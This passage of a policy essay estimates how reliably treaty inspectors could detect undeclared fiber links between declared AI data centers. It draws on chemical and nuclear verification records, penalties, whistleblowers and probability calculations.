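Syria declared its chemical weapons program in 2013. By the end of 2024, it had amended the declaration 20 times, adding a production facility, four research facilities and activities involving six more chemical warfare agents. The OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration since 2014 and resolved seven. Global Issues' *Nearly 8 years on, ‘gaps, inconsistencies, discrepancies’ remain over Syria chemical weapons* (2021) reports that samples from several large containers contained a chemical warfare agent that Syria had never declared producing.

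North Korea's nuclear declaration failed in a similar way. In 1992, IAEA samples indicated that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA cites North Korea as one of the cases that led to the 1997 Additional Protocol by showing that inspectors must also look for undeclared activities.

In both countries, physical evidence contradicted the paperwork. But light leaves no residue in a fiber, so inspectors could not take a sample to learn what a strand carried last month. They would have to rely on the strands, panels and transceivers they could find on site. A declaration would still help, because it would give them a specific claim to test. Proving that an operator omitted a cable would also be easier than proving that it trained a model over one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* similarly suggests that an agreement could define refusals to cooperate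 as violations in themselves.

### Penalties that cost more than a transceiver

A treaty binds governments, so each country would need a law that applies to its companies. The US Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations*, for example, are based on a 1998 act that lets the government demand declarations from private companies and send inspectors to their sites.

Fines under that act would be far too small for this purpose. The act originally set a maximum fine of $5,000 for each willful failure to keep or file required records, which is about the price of one coherent transceiver. A serious penalty for a large cloud company might be an order to stop training at both sites until inspectors had accounted for every fiber.

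Honest mistakes need different treatment because they are common. Of the 200 industrial inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024, 108 ended with a recommendation to add information to a declaration. Three of the sites turned out not to qualify for inspection, because of errors in the paperwork. An operator that corrects its own declaration within a few weeks should pay little or no penalty. Otherwise, it will have a reason to leave mistakes uncorrected.

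### Saboteurs, small carriers and governments

Carriers could reasonably worry that a central list of connections would help someone cut them. Leaving out the route would remove the most dangerous information, and the panel numbers could stay on the government's premises, like the cable plans. The OPCW already takes care with less sensitive data. Its guidance tells governments to use a code instead of their trading partner's name in an email about a mismatch, and to send confidential details through a secure system or by hand. Some risk would remain with any form useful to inspectors, because a stolen list of endpoints and capacities would show an attacker which sites depend on very few cables.

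The reporting burden on small carriers should be modest. Unlike the FCC's special access survey, this design would not cover whole networks, and a carrier with no connection to a declared site would file nothing. A carrier with two small services could report a range, such as 100 Gbit/s to 1 Tbit/s, instead of exact figures. According to BIS, most American chemical declarations already require only production ranges and information about the site.

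A much harder objection to answer is that a state-owned carrier may report whatever its government wants. If the same government also controls the site operator and the equipment makers, their reports can all agree and still be false. Inspectors would then need evidence the government doesn't control, such as a foreign supplier's sales records or their own findings at the site. In a country like China, which has its own carriers and equipment makers, declarations alone would be very weak evidence that no link exists.

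Powerful countries may also negotiate an exemption. Under the Additional Protocol, states with nuclear weapons can choose which measures they accept. The UK, for example, agreed to report nuclear research connected with countries that have no nuclear weapons, but not purely domestic work (UK government, 2024). A similar exemption for the United States and China would severely weaken an AI agreement, since they host most frontier AI development.

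A low threshold could also produce more reports than inspectors can handle, but they don't have to visit every site that files one. The OPCW carried out 200 inspections in 2024, when it could have inspected 5,072 facilities. It visited 39% of Schedule 1 facilities and about 3% of those in the two lowest-risk groups. Software could match the fiber reports, and inspectors could concentrate on unexplained mismatches, large increases in capacity and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is important because a careful evader would file reports that match.

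### Engineers and construction crews

People inside the companies could report what matching forms conceal. If *n* people know about a violation and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If we assume each insider has a 1% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report is 39% with 50 insiders but only 2% with two, which might be enough people to add a few transceivers. Real insiders' decisions are not independent, since a company can choose loyal staff or frighten a whole team. Wasil and colleagues list keeping the organization small as a way to evade whistleblower programs.

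A crew digging a trench would not normally know whether anyone had declared the cable. If contractors had to check the cable's link number before starting work, as they now call 811, a crew sent to splice an unnumbered cable into an AI site would know something was wrong. The check would only need to confirm that the number was valid for that address, so it would not reveal the customer or the capacity.

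Paying whistleblowers can also help. Wasil and colleagues point to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. After three people reported that Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds, the company paid $415 million and the whistleblowers received $83 million. At those rates, an engineer would receive at most $1,500 from a $5,000 fine, which is another reason to set penalties much higher.

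Rewards would be of little use to an engineer whose own government was behind the violation. Insiders need a way to reach the international inspectors directly, and the right to move abroad with their families might be worth more to them than cash. Since a government could block calls and messages, Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with employees. If inspectors interviewed randomly chosen network staff at every site, an engineer who spoke up would be harder to identify.

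Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so inspectors should check them before accusing anyone. The Additional Protocol gives a government the chance to explain an inconsistency before the IAEA draws a conclusion. The government normally gets that chance before the IAEA requests access, but the agency can request access first if a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Reports of extra transceivers would often justify that exception, because an operator could unplug the transceivers while writing its explanation.

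## How likely is an undeclared link to be found?

Nobody appears to have published a measured detection probability for an undeclared fiber link, so any estimate has to start from assumptions about each kind of evidence. Under the assumptions below, inspectors would find a new 300 km route within a year about 95% of the time. They would find leased strands 79% of the time if they could enter the sites and 30% if they couldn't. They would find an upgrade of a declared link a little less than half the time. All these figures fall if one trick defeats several kinds of evidence at once.

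### Combining the evidence

Suppose several kinds of evidence could each expose a link, and each succeeds or fails independently of the others. Inspectors then miss the link only if every kind fails:

detection probability = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Each *p* is the chance that one kind of evidence exposes the link within a year. For a new 300 km route, the assumed values are 0.6 for permits, 0.4 for imagery, 0.3 for carrier records and 0.7 for inspection of the two sites. The list includes carrier records because the operator might hire a carrier to build or maintain the cable.

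1 − (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 0.95

These inputs are illustrative. Permits get a fairly high value because a route this long needs many of them, and imagery gets a lower one because a fiber trench looks like many other trenches. No study shows that 0.6 is a better figure for permits than 0.4 or 0.8.

An operator that leases existing fiber strands needs few permits and digs no long trench, which leaves carrier records and site inspections as ways to find an undeclared link. If carrier records have a 0.3 chance of revealing the link, inspections have a 0.7 chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one reveals it is 1 − (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.79. If inspectors have no right to enter the sites, the chance falls to 0.3.

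We assume that equipment sales records have a 0.1 chance of revealing an undeclared upgrade to a declared link, because a large cloud company's orders would look ordinary. We assume a 0.4 chance for inspection, because a technician can unplug transceivers before a visit. For an undeclared path through a third party, we assume a 0.3 chance that the third party's records would reveal it and a 0.2 chance that inspection would, since every cable at both sites would be lawful.

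| Link | Permits | Imagery | Carrier or sales records | Inspection | Combined | Without inspection | Combined, with every input halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 300 km route | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Leased strands | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Upgrade of a declared link | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Path through a third party | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

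Even with every input halved, inspectors would find the new route about two times in three, but they would find leased strands less than half the time.

Better inspections would help most with leased strands and upgrades. For leased strands, raising the chance that inspection finds the link from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the overall chance of detection from 0.79 to 0.93. Mandatory declarations might raise the chance of finding the link through carrier records from 0.3 to 0.6. The overall chance would then be 0.88 with inspection still at 0.7, or 0.6 without inspection. For an upgrade, seals on unused equipment slots might raise the chance that inspection finds it from 0.4 to 0.8, which would bring the overall chance to 0.82.

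The formula counts any single success as a discovery, which overstates the value of permits and imagery, since a permit or a photograph of a trench would usually only give inspectors a reason to look harder. If they visit a site only after such a lead, both the lead and the visit have to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. The chance of finding the new route falls to 0.83 × 0.7 = 0.58, and the chance of finding leased strands falls to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Regular inspections of every site, with or without a lead, would find leased strands almost four times as often.

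### When several kinds of evidence fail together

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six "largely independent" layers of verification, including network taps, whistleblower programs and national intelligence. Permits, images and carrier records are harder to treat as independent, because they can all depend on the same company name.

If a carrier builds the 300 km route in its own name for a secret customer, that alone can keep permits, imagery and carrier records from exposing the link. Only inspection could then find it, so the detection probability falls from 0.95 to 0.7. Without inspection, it falls from 0.83 to zero.

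A cooperating government can do more damage, because it may control the permit offices, the carriers and the inspectors' access. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the government helps to hide the route and all four kinds of evidence fail. For the other 80%, raise the inputs to 0.75, 0.5, 0.375 and 0.875, so that each kind of evidence works as often overall as it did before. The calculation becomes:

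0.8 × [1 − (0.25 × 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.125)] ≈ 0.79

Inspectors now miss about one route in five instead of one in twenty, although no kind of evidence has become less reliable on average. Adding more evidence with the same weakness could never raise the chance of finding a route above 0.8.

To improve their chances of finding an undeclared link, inspectors need sources the inspected government doesn't control, such as foreign satellites or a foreign manufacturer's sales records. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives special support to independent verification by the United States and China, each of which has its own satellites and intelligence agencies. Whistleblowers and staff interviews together add less than two independent sources would, because a government can weaken both by frightening employees.

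Repeated visits can also miss a link for the same reason. Four visits a year, each with an independent 26% chance of finding the link, would have the combined 0.7 chance shown in the table. But if the drawings omit a cable entrance and the first team doesn't notice it, the next three teams may miss it too. Changing the team and the search method between visits would help.

A larger violation gives inspectors more chances to find it. Joining ten sites in a chain takes nine links. If each link has a 30% chance of discovery, inspectors have a 96% chance of finding at least one. With the same 20% risk that a single cause hides all nine, that chance falls to 79%.

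### False alarms

Inspectors also have to avoid accusing innocent operators. Suppose they screen all 1,225 pairs of sites in a group of 50, and two pairs have undeclared links. The screening flags 90% of the pairs that have such a link and 5% of those that don't:

- real alarms: 2 × 0.9 = 1.8
- false alarms: 1,223 × 0.05 ≈ 61
- share of alarms that are real: 1.8 ÷ 63 ≈ 3%

Therefore, 97% of the pairs flagged by a seemingly accurate screening method would be false alarms. Inspectors can reduce this share by giving every flagged pair a second, independent check. The table assumes that all checks are equally accurate.

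| Checks a pair has to fail | Pairs still flagged | Share that are real | Chance that a real link is still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 | 3% | 90% |
| 2 | 4.7 | 35% | 81% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 91% | 73% |

The last column is the price of fewer false alarms, because each check gives a real link another chance to escape.

The second check has to be able to correct the first one's errors. Suppose half the false alarms come from lawful new cables that pass near both sites, and the second check is a satellite image. The image would show a real trench for each of those cables, so it would not rule those alarms out. About 32 false alarms would remain, and only 5% of the remaining alarms would be real. Opening the panel where the cable ends would be a much better second check.

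Testing sites instead of pairs also reduces false alarms. If the two links involve four different sites, testing all 50 perimeters with the same accuracy would produce an average of 3.6 real alarms and 2.3 false ones, so 61% of the alarms would be real.

Nuclear inspectors face the same tradeoff when they search for secret facilities. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) recommends using cheap methods to pick out suspicious places and more reliable, expensive ones to check them. He compares this to pooled testing, in which a laboratory first tests many people's samples together and then retests a smaller group individually.

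### What it means to find nothing

A search that finds nothing is evidence that there is no link, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. Suppose inspectors start with a 10% suspicion that a particular operator has leased strands for an undeclared link. They search with a detection probability of 0.79 and find nothing. The remaining probability of a link is:

(0.1 × 0.21) ÷ (0.1 × 0.21 + 0.9) ≈ 2.3%

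The 0.21 is the chance of missing a real link. The 0.9 is the chance that there was no link to begin with, assuming inspectors eventually clear up any false alarm.

If inspectors can't enter the sites and have only a 0.3 probability of detecting an undeclared link, a search that finds nothing lowers their estimate that one exists from 10% to 7.2%. Finding nothing in carrier records alone should therefore change their minds very little.

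A second independent search with a 0.79 chance of detecting a link would reduce the 2.3% to about 0.5%. But if there is a 20% chance that the operator's method of hiding a link defeats every search, the probability that an undeclared link exists cannot fall below 2.2%, however many searches find nothing.

Two governments could also interpret the same clean inspection differently. At a detection probability of 0.79, a government that initially saw a 1% chance of an undeclared link would lower its estimate to 0.2%, while one that initially saw a 50% chance would lower its estimate to 17%. The second government might reasonably ask for another inspection, and the first might see that request as harassment.

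Prior suspicion also affects how inspectors should treat an alarm. In the screening example, about 3% of alarms were real because so few pairs had a link. If other evidence had already made a link between one pair 10% likely, the same alarm would raise that probability to 67%.

### The nuclear record

The IAEA has explicit detection goals. According to Baker, it samples the most sensitive nuclear material heavily enough to have a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity," roughly enough for one weapon. The IAEA sets this quantity at 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics argue that a weapon could need only an eighth to a half as much.

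The IAEA also has goals for detection speed, based on how long a government would need to turn the material into part of a weapon. The traditional goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for such material in spent fuel, and one year for material that needs more processing. A fiber agreement could set similar goals, such as a 90% chance of finding any undeclared link above 1 Tbit/s within a month.

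In about 50 years, no state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. That is encouraging, but governments may have chosen to cheat elsewhere instead.

Baker cites a count of seven states that pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Standard safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, research in Yugoslavia, and purchases abroad by South Korea. They worked only in North Korea. One success in seven is 14%, far below the 90–95% goal, although the IAEA had designed those safeguards for declared material, not secret facilities. All six missed programs came to light or ended before they produced a weapon.

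Iraq is the most relevant case for data centers. Inspectors visited declared facilities next to buildings that housed part of its nuclear weapons program, but the program was discovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Similarly, inspectors could regularly visit two declared data centers and never see an undeclared cable between them.

The failure in Iraq was the main reason for the Additional Protocol. Baker finds no known major failure under the Protocol but considers it nearly untested against secret weapons programs. Inspectors used it to find unexplained uranium particles at three sites in Iran, but other governments had told them about at least some of those sites. Such tips appear irreplaceable for finding undeclared facilities.

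Inspectors can also take a long time to reach a conclusion. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both kinds of agreement had undeclared nuclear material or activities. The pandemic was probably not the cause, since the figure for 2019 was 62 of 131.

Sensors that monitor for nuclear tests have the best detection record, having detected all six of North Korea's known explosions. An underground explosion shakes the ground for thousands of kilometers, but a working fiber link sends out no comparable signal. Inspectors looking for undeclared links should therefore expect results closer to the IAEA's record with secret facilities.

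All of these counts leave out violations that nobody has discovered.

### Published estimates for hidden AI chips

The published estimates closest to this problem concern hidden chips and data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a satellite image classifier by Joshua Clymer that found every data center above 10 MW (roughly 10,000 H100 chips) in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and none of the test sites was deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think that if a government tried to hide a data center, inspectors could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

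Their other evidence comes from sales. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, though knowing who owns a chip doesn't always show which building it is in. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the rest to their owners, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a plan for a US–China agreement. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who helped write the plan, reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. A reader's comment on the group's *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a related estimate that China could get 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement.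 This estimate assumes that both governments act competently. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

The 98.5% figure is the share of chips found, not the probability of detection, and a government might be almost certain to get away with hiding the other 1.5%. Missing a similar share of fiber would be serious, because 1.5% of a 432-strand cable is about six strands, or three pairs, which could carry more than 150 Tbit/s.

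According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, several methods together make it "highly unlikely" that an evader could keep such an operation secret. This judgment is qualitative, and it concerns training that the agreement forbids. The operator of sites A and B, by contrast, is allowed to have its chips and to do large training runs at each site, so most of what inspectors saw there would be legal.

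Researchers know even less about some hiding places. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), nobody had seriously investigated how easily inspectors could detect seabed data centers.

None of these figures applies directly to fiber, because a fiber link uses far less power than a hidden data center. A hidden data center needs power and cooling, and Scher and Thiergart put the demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. The transceivers for a full fiber pair draw only about 1 kW at each end. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the AI Futures plan, report that about 99% of AI-relevant computing power is in large data centers that could be declared. If so, linking declared sites may be a more attractive way to cheat than collecting hidden chips.

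### How much certainty does deterrence need?

A reader's comment on Cankaya's *A system overview* gives a simple rule for deterrence: the probability of detection times the penalty must exceed the gain from cheating. If inspectors would find leased strands 79% of the time, the penalty must be at least 1.3 times the gain. The minimum rises to 3.3 times the gain at 30%, and to ten times at 10%, the figure for an upgrade without inspection.

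Penalties for a company can reach those multiples. If an undeclared link were worth $1 billion, an order to stop training at both sites could easily cost the company more than $3.3 billion. So even a modest chance of detection could deter a company whose government enforces the agreement.

The same commenter warns that the rule works only if an alarm means cheating. In the screening example, each site belongs to 49 pairs, and each pair has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If those chances are independent, an honest site has a 92% chance of at least one alarm, compared with 99% for a site with one undeclared link. If every alarm led to a penalty, cheating would raise the operator's risk of a penalty by only seven percentage points, so the penalty would have to be about 14 times the gain to deter cheating. Penalties should therefore require a confirmed finding.

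A government that expects a decisive military advantage may not care about any penalty its rival can impose. The purpose of verification is then to warn the rival in time to respond, and a suspicious rival might not accept a 17%, or even a 2%, chance that an undeclared link goes undetected.

An article in War on the Rocks argues that trying to remove this uncertainty can create new problems. Each added assurance may expose valuable secrets, and limits that protect them leave some uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand still more assurance. The nuclear goal of 90–95% is a reasonable starting point for negotiators, but except for new routes, inspectors would need regular access to the sites to come close to it.

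### How soon must inspectors find the link?

*Introducing Plan A* reports that a secret project with 1.5% of the world's chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Inspectors looking for an undeclared link between declared sites have much less time, because the operator can use all the chips it already has. In Epoch AI's scenario, for example, the training run takes 100 days.

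The next table converts the yearly probabilities to shorter periods, assuming that the chance of discovery is the same every day.

| Link | Within a month | Within 100 days | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 300 km route | 22% | 56% | 95% |
| Leased strands, with inspection | 12% | 35% | 79% |
| Upgrade, with inspection | 5% | 16% | 46% |
| Leased strands, without inspection | 3% | 9% | 30% |

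The chance of finding the new route should be higher than the table suggests, because the search can start before anyone uses the cable. At a mile a day, one crew would need 186 working days, or about 37 weeks, to build the route. Adding a 100-day training run brings the total to about a year, so the 95% figure is a fair estimate of the chance of finding the link before the run ends. More crews would shorten construction but would also be easier to notice.

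Leasing and upgrading take much less time. Inspectors with a 26% chance of finding a link on each visit would need eight visits, or one about every 12 days, to have a 90% chance of finding it within 100 days. Seals, cameras and meters that work continuously would be more practical.

A late discovery could still lead to a penalty, but cutting the fiber would not undo the training. By then, the operator could have copied the finished model elsewhere.
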